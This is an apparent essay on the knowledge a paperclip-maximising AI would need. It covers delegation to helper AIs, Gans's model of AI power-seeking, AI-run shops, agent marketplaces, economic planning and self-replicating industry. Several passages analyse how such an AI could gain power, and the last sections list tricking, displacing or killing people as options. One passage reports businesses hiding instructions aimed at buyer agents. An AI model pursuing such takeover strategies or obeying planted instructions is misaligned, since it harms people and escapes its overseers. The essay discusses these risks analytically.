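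Copying avoids most of that difficulty. An exact copy has the same goal without anybody having to write it down, and a thousand copies can do far more than one. But the wording of the goal matters much more here than it did for whether the AI should sell its clips. Copies of an AI that wants clips to exist would be allies, but if the goal is to have clips in its own collection, as in LessWrong's version, each copy would want them for itself. Copies that learn from different work might also develop different goals. And copies are poor at checking each other's work because they share the same weaknesses, as Anthropic found when an AI chief executive supervised the shopkeeper in its office shop.

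The clip maker could also divide the work into limited tasks. One helper could find out which officials have the power to close the plant, another could draft letters to them, and a third could look for flaws in a bank's software. None of the helpers would hold any power, and the clip maker would combine their results. Gans rules this out by assuming that gaining power requires a power-seeking specialist. But he also suggests that this specialist could hand over the technology of power when it finished, and it's not clear why a research helper couldn't do the same. The clip maker would then be in the same position as in the example of the engineer and the bearing. If it doesn't understand its helpers' plans, it can't tell whether they will work or whom they will benefit.

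Gans says the disaster becomes possible again if an AI can improve itself without creating a separate AI and can hold its improved self to the original goal. He says that his paper can't settle whether an AI can do both.

Gans's model also assumes that the helper is certain to take everything. Suppose instead that a helper would raise output from 1 million clips a day to 100 million if it stayed loyal, and cut it to zero if it didn't. An AI that maximizes the expected number of clips would switch the helper on if the chance of loyalty were above 1%. In his VoxEU article, Gans allows that the disaster might happen if AIs could solve the control problem "with perfect confidence", but this AI would take the risk with much less confidence. The model also requires the clip maker to be clever enough to see the danger. The people in the story switch on a clip maker despite the danger, and a moderately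 clever AI could make the same mistake.

Gans presents his result as conditions that would give some reassurance if they held, and says it isn't a call for complacency. He ends by warning that a person who builds an AI to seek power from the start is a greater risk.

### Hiring people in San Francisco

At a more basic level, today's AI agents delegate physical work because they have no hands. Andon Labs gave an AI agent, Luna, $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and turn a profit. The shop, Andon Market, opened in San Francisco on April 1, 2026. Luna posted jobs on Indeed, interviewed the applicants and hired staff, according to the Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*. It also found painters through Yelp, instructed them by phone, paid them and left a review, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював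 магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian article based on Bloomberg's reporting. Painting is easy to delegate because a photo is enough to check whether the wall is the right colour.

Luna found it harder to manage the staff. One worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Andon Labs eventually asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and to consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the lab reviewed and carried out the recommendation. Lukas Petersson, one of the lab's founders, thought a human boss would have acted much sooner.

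In the contractor formula, Luna's chance of catching the lateness was high but the penalty was zero, because the worker lost nothing from the warnings it sent or the extra training it arranged. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which draws on a *New York Times* report, says that Luna answered 27 late arrivals with some version of "no worries". Luna also approved every request for time off, even when that left nobody to open the shop.

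The staff supply much of the knowledge that Luna lacks. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a clerk who told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was almost as if he ran the shop and an AI had a checklist. Luna mistook an electrical cover built into the floor for a loose coaster and kept asking him to pick it up. When it sent him to check something in the back, he sometimes ignored it to avoid leaving the sales floor unattended. The clerk was using the local knowledge that Hayek wrote about, and the shop probably runs better because its staff don't follow every instruction.

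Andon Labs does some of the managing too. It formally employs the workers, guarantees their pay and helped with the permits. According to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), Andon Labs had to step in several times because Luna did not reliably follow labour law unless the workers paid attention to it. Luna's own blog post, Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, says that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and consults a "Board" when its tools break or it is unsure about strategy. The two accounts are compatible, but they do not show that Luna could handle the legal side of employing people.

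The shop has lost money. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that soon after the opening, Luna said it could make a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. Luna calculated that it needed about $500 a day in sales to break even. After about five months, etailment reports, the shop had taken in roughly $20,000, or about $130 a day. The AI alone had cost about $20,000, and the shop had a little over $60,000 left.

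The true loss is probably larger than the $40,000 fall in the balance. If sales went into the same account, about $60,000 went out. Rent is $7,500 a month, so five months' rent and the AI bill come to $57,500. That leaves $2,500 for stock, decoration and the wages of several people, so Andon Labs must be paying for some of this separately.

Delegation doesn't seem to be the main reason for the losses, because Luna chose the stock and prices itself. It charged $48 for a history of the atomic bomb that normally sells for $25. A clerk who talks to customers all day might have chosen better stock and prices.

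### A café without pastries

Mona, the AI agent at Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, had even more to delegate. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, an early and upbeat report, says that Mona negotiated contracts with suppliers, hired staff and managed purchasing. According to Fortune (2026), Mona advertised for a barista, screened the applications and interviewed people by phone.

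Mona's purchasing was odd from the beginning. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, so it ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for the sandwiches. The baristas put its strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them. The baristas could see at once what was wrong with these orders, but Mona got their feedback only after it had paid.

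By November the café made fewer than 10 sales on most days, and on many days Mona cost at least as much to run as the café took in, according to Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026). Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), a Vietnamese report, describes one likely reason. In the summer Mona noticed that some unsold pastries were being thrown away, so it stopped ordering pastries and fresh food altogether. The only food left was a wrapped chocolate ball that keeps at room temperature. At lunchtime, office workers and families came in, asked for something to eat and left.

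The newsvendor rule shows what was wrong with this. If a pastry costs $1 and sells for $3, a missed sale costs $2 and a leftover costs $1, so the café should buy enough to meet demand on about two days in three. It would throw some pastries away on most of those days and sell out on the remaining days. Aiming for no leftovers makes sense only if a sale earns almost nothing. The baristas could see people walking out, whether or not they knew the formula. The café had a wall telephone for giving Mona feedback, but according to Kenh14 it only repeated the opening hours.

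Mona didn't use what the baristas knew, even though they seem to have had no reason to hide it. In a standard principal–agent problem, they would have had such a reason. An AI that isn't ready to learn from whoever does a delegated task loses much of the benefit of delegating it.

### Buying from other AI agents

An AI could also have another AI do its shopping. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market for studying this. In the larger version, 100 customers each had an AI assistant that could search, send messages and pay, and 300 businesses each had an AI that answered questions and made offers. The businesses were Mexican restaurants in one set of tests and building contractors in another.

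Each customer wanted certain items and amenities, such as live music or parking, and a purchase that missed any of them was worthless. A complete order was worth twice its average price. If the average price was $10, an assistant that paid $9 for the right meal gained its customer $11, while one that paid $9 at a restaurant without the parking its customer wanted lost the customer $9. The search results did not show all the menus and amenities, so the assistants had to ask about them.

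When Bansal and colleagues gave the assistants the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. With an ordinary text search, the leading models still did better than a buyer who takes the cheapest restaurant with the right menu and ignores the amenities. But when the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned.

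The assistants also accepted the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time, which gave the fastest business an advantage of 10 to 30 times over slower ones. Suppose three mills offer the clip plant wire at $900, $950 and $1,000 a tonne, and their offers arrive in random order. A buyer that always takes the first offer pays $950 a tonne on average, which costs the plant $18,250 a year more than taking the cheapest. The plant's AI could prevent this without any knowledge of steel by telling the buyer to wait for three quotes.

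Some businesses in the tests cheated by claiming awards they hadn't won, making up reviews, spreading rumours about food poisoning at rivals, or hiding instructions to the assistant in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to these tactics. GPT-4o and two small open models often sent all their payments to the business that had hidden instructions. All these models are now old, and newer ones may be more patient and harder to fool.

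Bansal and colleagues point out that the customers in their study lost money because their assistants made mistakes, not because of a conflict of interest. The contractor formula doesn't help with mistakes, because an assistant that takes the first offer gains nothing by it, and a threat to end its contract gives it no better reason to wait. The principal has to find the mistake and change the instructions, or use a different model.

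### Bargaining that the owner cannot judge

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested the same idea with real people and real goods. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, and each got $100 to spend. Claude agents then spent a week posting the items, haggling and closing deals on the employees' behalf without consulting them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The interviews took less than ten minutes, so the agents had to guess much of what people wanted. One agent guessed its employee's tastes well enough to buy him exactly the same snowboard he already owned, but it had not asked whether he had one.

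Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, and only one run's deals were real. In two of the runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20. In one run Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, and in another Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect, so people with a weaker agent couldn't make up for it that way.

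The employees barely noticed the difference between Opus and Haiku. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results of their Opus run and 11 preferred those of their Haiku run.

Bargaining is like replacing a bearing, because the owner sees the price the agent got but not the price a better agent would have got. Anthropic could measure the difference only because it sold the same things several times. The clip plant can't make that comparison when it sells a used machine, because it can sell the machine only once.

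The plant's AI could instead divide similar purchases between two buying agents and compare the average prices they pay. Suppose prices vary by chance with a standard deviation of $10 and one agent pays $2.50 less on average. By the standards used earlier for price tests, the AI would need about 250 purchases from each agent to be reasonably sure of detecting the difference. It might buy that many spare parts and items of stationery, and it can look up the market price of wire. But it may buy only two or three bending machines in ten years, and to judge whether its agent overpaid for one, it would need to know something about bending machines.

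## Doing without the market: own production and planning

An AI that can't tell whether it overpaid for a bending machine could build one instead. It would then have no seller to judge, but it would have to know how to make gears, motors and hardened steel, or buy them. If it made everything itself, it would need no suppliers, customers or money. How much would it still have to know?

### What a firm learns when it makes its own wire

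In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) asked why firms do anything in-house. If prices coordinate production as well as economists usually say, a clip plant could be a group of separate traders, each renting a machine and buying half-finished clips from the next. Something close to this existed in the Lancashire cotton industry, where a weaver could rent power and a room and get looms and yarn on credit. But people inside a firm mostly follow instructions. Coase argued that using a market has costs, because a buyer has to find out the relevant prices and negotiate contracts that cover whatever might go wrong. A firm gains by doing the work itself as long as directing the work costs less than using the market.

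Oliver Williamson later argued that firms are likely to replace markets when people can't foresee everything, some of them will cheat, and the equipment is useful to only one customer (summarised in Davidson 2024, *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*). Suppose the clip plant wants a gauge of wire that nobody else buys, and a mill would need a $100,000 machine to make it. Once the mill has the machine, the plant can demand a price barely above the running costs. The mill can foresee this, so it won't buy the machine without a long contract, and the plant may find it easier to own the machine itself.

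Suppose the plant's AI decides to make ordinary wire as well. It can buy wire rod, the thick coil from which mills draw wire, for $700 a tonne, and drawing costs another $200. That saves $100 a day compared with buying wire, so a drawing machine that costs $73,000 pays for itself in two years. The AI now needs to know how reliable the rod maker is instead of how reliable the wire mill is, and it also needs to know how to clean the rod, how fast to pull it and when a die has worn out.

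The machine can also draw 10 tonnes a day, and the plant uses one. To run it at full capacity, the AI has to sell the other nine tonnes to people who make fences and nails, so it leaves one market only to enter another. Making its own steel would leave an even larger surplus, since even a small steelworks makes hundreds of thousands of tonnes a year and the plant needs 365. An AI can't become self-sufficient in clips at the scale of one plant, so it has to become very large or keep trading.

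The economist Murray Rothbard, whom Davidson follows, argued that a firm can't do this indefinitely, because it can judge a stage of its own production only by comparing it with an outside price. We can tell that drawing wire saves the clip plant $100 a day because other people sell wire for $1,000 a tonne. If the plant bought every wire mill in the world, that price would disappear, and the drawing department could lose money for years without anybody noticing. Rothbard concluded that a firm that owned everything would be in complete chaos. This is a serious problem for a firm that wants a profit, but an AI with a production goal can use a plan to work out how many clips it must give up to run each stage.

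### Steel that takes steel to make

Suppose the AI owns a steelworks and a power station. Making a unit of steel takes 0.1 units of steel and 0.4 units of energy. Making a unit of energy takes 0.2 units of steel and 0.1 units of energy. The AI wants 100 units of steel left over for clips.

To make 100 units of steel, it needs 10 more units of steel and 40 of energy. Making those takes another 9 units of steel and 8 of energy, which in turn take 2.5 and 4.4, and so on. The AI doesn't have to follow this chain forever, because it can write down the totals, S for steel and E for energy, and solve for both at once:

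S = 0.1S + 0.2E + 100

E = 0.4S + 0.1E

The answer is about 123 units of steel and 55 of energy. Of the 123, about 12 go back into the steelworks and 11 into the power station.

The economist Wassily Leontief developed this method, called input–output analysis, in the 1930s. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reports that he used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. The US government now publishes tables of what 402 industries buy from one another. A computer can process a square table of that size, which has 161,604 entries, almost instantly. But compiling the tables requires surveying businesses and takes years, and the latest set covers 2017.

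### Prices in a plan without money

The equations above assume there is only one way to make each thing and nothing runs out. Suppose instead that the AI has 10 tonnes of steel and 12 megawatt-hours (MWh) of energy a day, and two ways to make clips. Thin clips use less steel but need heat treatment to keep their shape.

| | Steel (tonnes) | Energy (MWh) |
|---|---|---|
| A million standard clips | 1 | 1 |
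| A million thin clips | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Available each day | 10 | 12 |

If the AI makes a million standard clips and b million thin ones, writing a for the number of millions of standard clips, its problem is a small linear programme:

make a + b as large as possible, with a + 0.8b ≤ 10 and a + 1.6b ≤ 12

The best plan is to make 8 million standard clips and 2.5 million thin ones, or 10.5 million in all. Making only standard clips would use up the steel at 10 million and leave 2 MWh unused, while making only thin ones would use up the energy at 7.5 million.

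With an eleventh tonne of steel, the best plan would yield 11.25 million clips. The shadow price of steel, meaning the extra output from one more unit of it, is therefore 750,000 clips a tonne. The same calculation for energy gives 250,000 clips per MWh. The AI can use these prices to make other decisions, even though nobody pays them. Suppose it could recover a tonne of steel from scrap by using 2.5 MWh. It would gain 750,000 clips and lose 625,000, so it should recover the steel. If recovery took 3.5 MWh, it should leave the scrap alone. Whoever runs the scrap furnace needs only the two shadow prices and the furnace's own figures, much as Hayek's users of tin needed only its price.

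An AI that abolished money would still have to decide how much energy its steel was worth, and the answer would change with supply. If the AI had more than 12 tonnes of steel a day, energy alone would limit output and the shadow price of steel would fall to zero. Continuing to recover scrap would then reduce output, because recovery uses energy.

The market price of steel reflects offers from people who each know something about steel, while a shadow price is calculated from the figures in the plan and is only as accurate as those figures.

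### The argument about planning

Economists have argued for a century about whether a whole country could work like this. Ludwig von Mises began the debate in 1920 by arguing that without private ownership of mines and machines there would be no market prices for them, so planners would have no way to compare the many methods of producing things. Oskar Lange replied in 1936 that a planning board could set the prices itself and correct them by trial and error. Hayek objected that Lange had assumed the planners already knew what people wanted and what resources existed, when people have to discover these things.

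In a 1967 essay quoted in Martinelli's *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, Lange suggested that an electronic computer could solve the equations "in less than a second", which would make the market look like an old-fashioned calculating machine. Some governments were interested in planning by computer. According to Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning*, Victor Glushkov proposed a national computer network to the Soviet authorities in 1962. It would have cost more than a trillion dollars in today's money, and they never built it. Chile started a smaller version using telex machines in 1971, but the project ended with the coup of 1973.

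Lange was probably right about the computing, at least for a simple enough plan, but fast computing doesn't supply the figures the plan needs. Suppose the AI believes that a unit of steel takes 0.3 units of energy to make, when it takes 0.4. It plans for 120 units of steel and builds a power station that makes 40 units of energy. The power station uses 4 of these itself, which leaves enough for only 90 units of steel. After the two plants take their share of steel, the AI has 73 units for clips instead of 100.

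Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, treat limits on information and limits on computation separately, and argue that AI eases both. In their model, a headquarters deals with several local managers, each of whom knows how to run one site. If a manager can't pass that knowledge on, the manager should own the site. Ownership gives the manager something to fall back on if negotiations with headquarters fail, and so more reason to learn the job well. AI can turn some of this knowledge into data, for example by reading old records or learning from recordings of skilled workers. Headquarters can then own the knowledge along with the site.

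It still has to process all that data. Suppose there are N sites and headquarters can handle K of them. Let λ be the number of times more valuable an extra bit of effort becomes when one owner coordinates the sites, and let α be the fraction of its uncoordinated value that a manager could get without headquarters. If the managers are alike, central ownership is certain to be better when

λ > (N ÷ K) × (1 + α(N + 1) ÷ (N − 1))

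With 100 sites and α = 0.2, a headquarters that can handle 10 sites needs coordination to make effort about 12 times as valuable. If AI lets it handle all 100, a factor of 1.2 is enough. (Central ownership may be better below these figures too, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.)

The case for local ownership in this model depends on managers wanting a share of the proceeds. If the clip maker put copies of itself in charge of its sites, and the copies kept its goal, they would learn the job without owning anything. That would remove one reason to decentralise, though the copies would still have to send what they learned to headquarters, and headquarters would have to be able to use it.

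Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point to firms that centralised long before modern AI. In the 1980s, a program at the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies told each shop when to mix dough, when to bake and when to hand out free samples. From 1987, Walmart linked its shops to headquarters by satellite, and central managers came to decide what each shop should stock. These examples show that local knowledge can be codified, but they are weak evidence that planning can replace markets, because both firms still relied on market prices for flour, trucks and wages. *The Nature of the Firm*, borrowing a phrase, calls such firms "islands of conscious power". Davidson thinks their planning works only because of the markets around them. He cites General Motors, which in the 1920s had elaborate systems for reporting to headquarters but discovered in a downturn that it had no reliable data on sales of its own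 cars. It had to get reports from dealers and pay an outside firm for figures on new registrations.

Knowledge can also move from headquarters to local businesses. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a comment on Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's chapter, Goldfarb observes that much of a restaurant chain's unwritten knowledge is at headquarters, where people understand marketing and supply chains, while the local routine is already in a manual. An AI that gave a single restaurant the headquarters' skills could let it leave the chain. By the same reasoning, whatever makes the clip maker's own planning easier may also make its suppliers and rivals more capable. Goldfarb also doubts that a model of firms supports conclusions about socialism.

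### Does the argument apply to a planner that only wants clips?

Some critics think that no improvement in AI could make central planning work, because the knowledge it needs doesn't exist until people trade. Cosmos Institute gives the example of the Walkman. Sony's surveys found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record, but its co-founder Akio Morita launched one anyway in 1979, and people then found that they wanted it. Davidson borrows an example from the economist Lynne Kiesling, who says she couldn't tell you what she would pay for a can of sparkling water without knowing the circumstances. A planner who asked her in advance would learn very little, because her answer depends on whether she is standing next to a free drinking fountain or has just walked five miles in the heat.

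These examples are about what people want. Martinelli's definition of planning requires that each person get the car, or other good, they would have chosen in a free market, so just making 500 cars for a town of 1,000 people is not enough. An AI with a production goal has no customers to choose for. Mises asked how planners could tell which projects serve the most urgent needs, but for this AI the only need is more clips. Its shadow prices are all in the same unit, so it can compare a railway with a furnace directly. That removes much of the difficulty, and the strongest arguments against socialist planning don't carry over to a clip maker that can ignore what people want.

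But Hayek's argument was also about means. Cosmos Institute mentions a farmer who knows that one corner of a field drains poorly. The clip maker could also use this knowledge before building a factory there. But the knowledge doesn't arise from exchange, and the AI could get it by digging a hole. It could also find out whether a new furnace works by building one and counting the clips. It needs trial and error, which a market provides but which is also possible without one.

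A market has an advantage in deciding what to try. Morita's colleagues were against the Walkman, but he could go ahead because he ran the company and had customers to appeal to. If his colleagues had planned production for the whole world, nobody else could have tried it. A single AI that dismisses a good way of making steel may never discover its mistake, because no competitor will try the method. The AI could restore some competition without money by setting up rival teams with different ideas and giving more steel to the ones that make more clips.

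Davidson also argues that AI can't be entrepreneurial, because it learns from past data and so only looks backward. This was easier to defend in 2024. Since then, as Binder notes, AI systems have solved long-standing open problems in mathematics with original proofs that were not in their training data. Martinelli's version is harder to test. He argues that only entrepreneurs are "proactive", meaning able to generate new goals, and that a planned economy would therefore lack something essential. But the clip maker only needs new instrumental goals, such as building a better furnace, and Martinelli gives no clear reason why it couldn't invent those.

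### Factories that build factories

The mathematician John von Neumann worked on two parts of the problem of self-sufficiency. In the 1940s he showed in theory how a machine could build a copy of itself, including its building instructions. He also worked out how fast an economy could grow if it put everything it made back into production. QuantEcon's *Von Neumann Growth Model (and a Generalization)* sets out the method, which starts from a list of activities and how much of each good each one uses up and produces.

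Suppose the steelworks and power station use up their inputs in each round of production, and the AI puts all the output into the next round. Steel and energy can then both grow by a factor of 2.6 a round if the AI makes about 1.4 units of energy for every unit of steel. The earlier plan made only 0.44 units of energy per unit of steel, because the AI wanted to take steel out of the system. An AI that wants the most steel after twenty rounds should spend most of them making more energy than steel, then switch to steel near the end.

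This is an instance of what economists call the turnpike theorem, named after the way drivers on a long journey will detour to use a fast road. Binder applies it to the US economy in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*. Over a long enough period, a planner who wants electricity and a planner who wants shoes should both start by building the same machinery, metalworks and power stations, and turn to their own product only at the end. Presumably the same goes for paperclips. A patient clip maker might make very few clips for years, and its goal would be hard to guess from what it built. Its knowledge would also be hard to tell apart from that of a planner with a different goal, since both would have to know how to expand heavy industry in general.

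In 1980, a NASA summer study designed a factory that would dig up lunar soil, run on sunlight and build a copy of itself on the moon within a year. The initial factory would weigh about 100 tonnes. Its designers expected it to make most of its parts by weight but import a small fraction from Earth, mainly light things that are hard to make, such as electronics.

That small fraction becomes a problem as the factories multiply. Suppose each new 100-tonne factory needs 5 tonnes of imports, and every factory makes one copy a year. The first copy needs 5 tonnes of imports, but in the tenth year 512 factories make 512 copies, which need 2,560 tonnes. The factories are 95% self-sufficient throughout, but they still need a supplier whose output doubles every year. Until they can make the last 5% themselves, their operator has to know that supplier at least as well as the clip plant's operator has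 to know its mill.

### How fast could machines copy an industrial economy?

Binder estimates how fast a fully automated economy could grow with present-day methods if robots and AI did all the work. He takes the US input–output tables, adds the equipment each industry needs and how fast it wears out, and computes von Neumann's maximum growth rate. He finds that physical output could double about once a year. The need for robots hardly slows this growth, since a humanoid robot that costs $30,000 and replaces a worker at $30 an hour around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. *AI Industrial Takeoff Part 1* estimates that even if robots and computing were ten times as expensive, the economy could still double in just over two years with factories running at their current hours.

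Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery to grow that fast right away. In *Part 2*, with consumption held at its present level, energy production takes about four years to double and another two to double again. Investing 0.1% of US output each year in a self-copying industrial sector would double the economy's total output in about twelve years, compared with about five years for investing 13%. But even 0.1% of US output is around $30 billion a year, more than 80,000 times what the clip plant earns, so the plant's AI would need backers.

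Such an economy would not need customers. In the comments on *Part 1*, one reader asks who would buy a car every other day if output doubled every month. Another replies that somebody who landed on an alien planet could build larger and larger automated factories whether or not the local animals wanted the product. Binder's figures support the reply, because they exclude consumer goods unless some industry uses them to make something else. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* then removes some of what is left, including offices, payroll systems and lunches for miners.

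According to a note published with *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), which introduces a discussion of this work, Binder has shown that such an explosion is possible but has said very little about how likely it is. The method also leaves out most of the knowledge that the growth would require. It measures inputs in dollars for about 400 industries, while the economy makes millions of products. An AI could learn from the tables how many dollars' worth of machinery a steelworks needs, but not how to build one. Binder assumes that the AI workers know what human workers know, so his results can't show how much knowledge that is.

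### The last few imports

Computer chips are likely to be among the hardest things for an AI to make itself. The most advanced ones come mainly from factories in Taiwan, which print them with machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Those machines contain mirrors from Germany and parts from thousands of suppliers in other countries. An AI that made all its own steel would still depend on these factories and suppliers for advanced chips.

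In the discussion under *Part 1*, one commenter suspects that chips could delay the whole explosion, because the industry is very complex and slow to expand. Binder doubts it, since chips are a small fraction of the equipment that a fast-growing economy needs, but he allows that the tables may obscure the problem by counting chips as part of a larger industry. An input's share of cost is a poor guide to whether a shortage of it can hold up production. In 2011, carmakers had to stop selling some colours for lack of a pigment that made up a tiny part of the price of a car.

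An AI has a further reason to worry about chips, because it runs on them. If a fifth of its chips fail each year and it can't buy more, it will have a third of them left after five years. Neyer, who warned that an AI could destroy itself by misjudging what it depends on, suggests that one sign an AI could soon do without people would be a sealed data centre where machines do all the repairs, using old consumer electronics thrown in from outside. He thinks this is a long way off because, when he was at Google, even getting a robot to plug in optical cables reliably was very hard. Donald Hobson replies that the AI's robots could take ten times as long as people over every job and still be good enough, provided they were reliable and could build more robots. That seems right if the AI can wait, but it can wait only while it has enough working chips.

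Robot production also has bottlenecks. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Most parts are plentiful, but the tightest constraint is precision reducers, the gearboxes that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. The world's entire supply of suitable reducers would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. They expect suppliers to expand, and think a sudden surge in demand at the end of 2027 could plausibly raise humanoid output to 5 to 10 million a year by the end of 2030. An AI that planned its robot production from a table of industries would probably overlook reducers.

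### The people it needs in the meantime

Until robots can build robots, people will have to build them. Denain and Rivière calculate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's largest, with 40,000 workers to build the factories and another 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. The AI would have to recruit, train and keep these workers, and current examples of AIs managing clerks and baristas suggest that it might find this hard.

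It might also gain more from understanding people in this period than at any other time. *The Industrial Explosion* describes an early stage in which AI directs human workers. Its rough guesses are that this could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years, with a factor of about two from more productive workers, two from more people doing manual work, and three from better-run organisations. The largest factor comes from better management, which mostly involves dealing with people.

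Where the AI builds also matters. According to Denain and Rivière, new factories take six to nine months in China at best and usually two years or more in the West. Binder expects that if one American state banned the robots, the builders would move to another. To take advantage of these differences, the AI would have to know which governments would let it build and what they wanted in return. Binder also expects a rush for machinery and construction workers to raise the prices of physical goods at first, so the AI would have to know how investors and rival buyers would behave.

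Even a self-sufficient AI might have to deal with people who owned something it wanted. The commenter with the alien planet says the AI could offer them some of its product in exchange, trick them, push them out or kill them. It has to know what they want in order to trade with them, and what they believe in order to trick them. Force requires the least understanding of their tastes, but the AI still has to know how well they can fight back. An AI strong enough not to care about that could ignore what people think, though by then it would probably have learned a great deal about them.

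### A world devoted to paperclips

The computer scientist Venkat Arun suggests in *Let's make paperclips!* that a world committed to making paperclips would be "surprisingly rich", unlike the dead planet covered in wire that people usually imagine. It would need enormous amounts of steel and energy, expeditions to other planets, and science and engineering on a vast scale. Its machines might study whether they could reach iron beyond the solar system, or fuse lighter elements into iron economically. Arun thinks there might even be play and art, if creative thought depended on them. He compares this with evolution, which selected only for reproduction but produced music and friendship.

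He says plainly that such a system would be a catastrophe for humanity. His point about science and engineering is the more convincing one, since an AI that wants as many clips as possible could use almost any knowledge of physics. His claim about play and art is much more speculative. Evolution had no planner to remove whatever didn't help, but a clip maker that found a way to think creatively without art would have no reason to keep art.

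Arun thinks the result depends on whether some central authority keeps enforcing the goal. Without one, machines that spent a little more on copying themselves and a little less on clips would gradually take over, and clip-making might survive only as a habit. Some machines might save material by making smaller clips, as in the plan above, though nobody would have chosen it. With a central controller, the civilisation would be more like a single body, but parts of it would still go wrong, as cells do in cancer. The controller would face the old problem of checking its helpers, now spread over whole planets. Arun expects that destroying rogue machines would sometimes take more resources than tolerating them, so a few would survive by staying hard to find.
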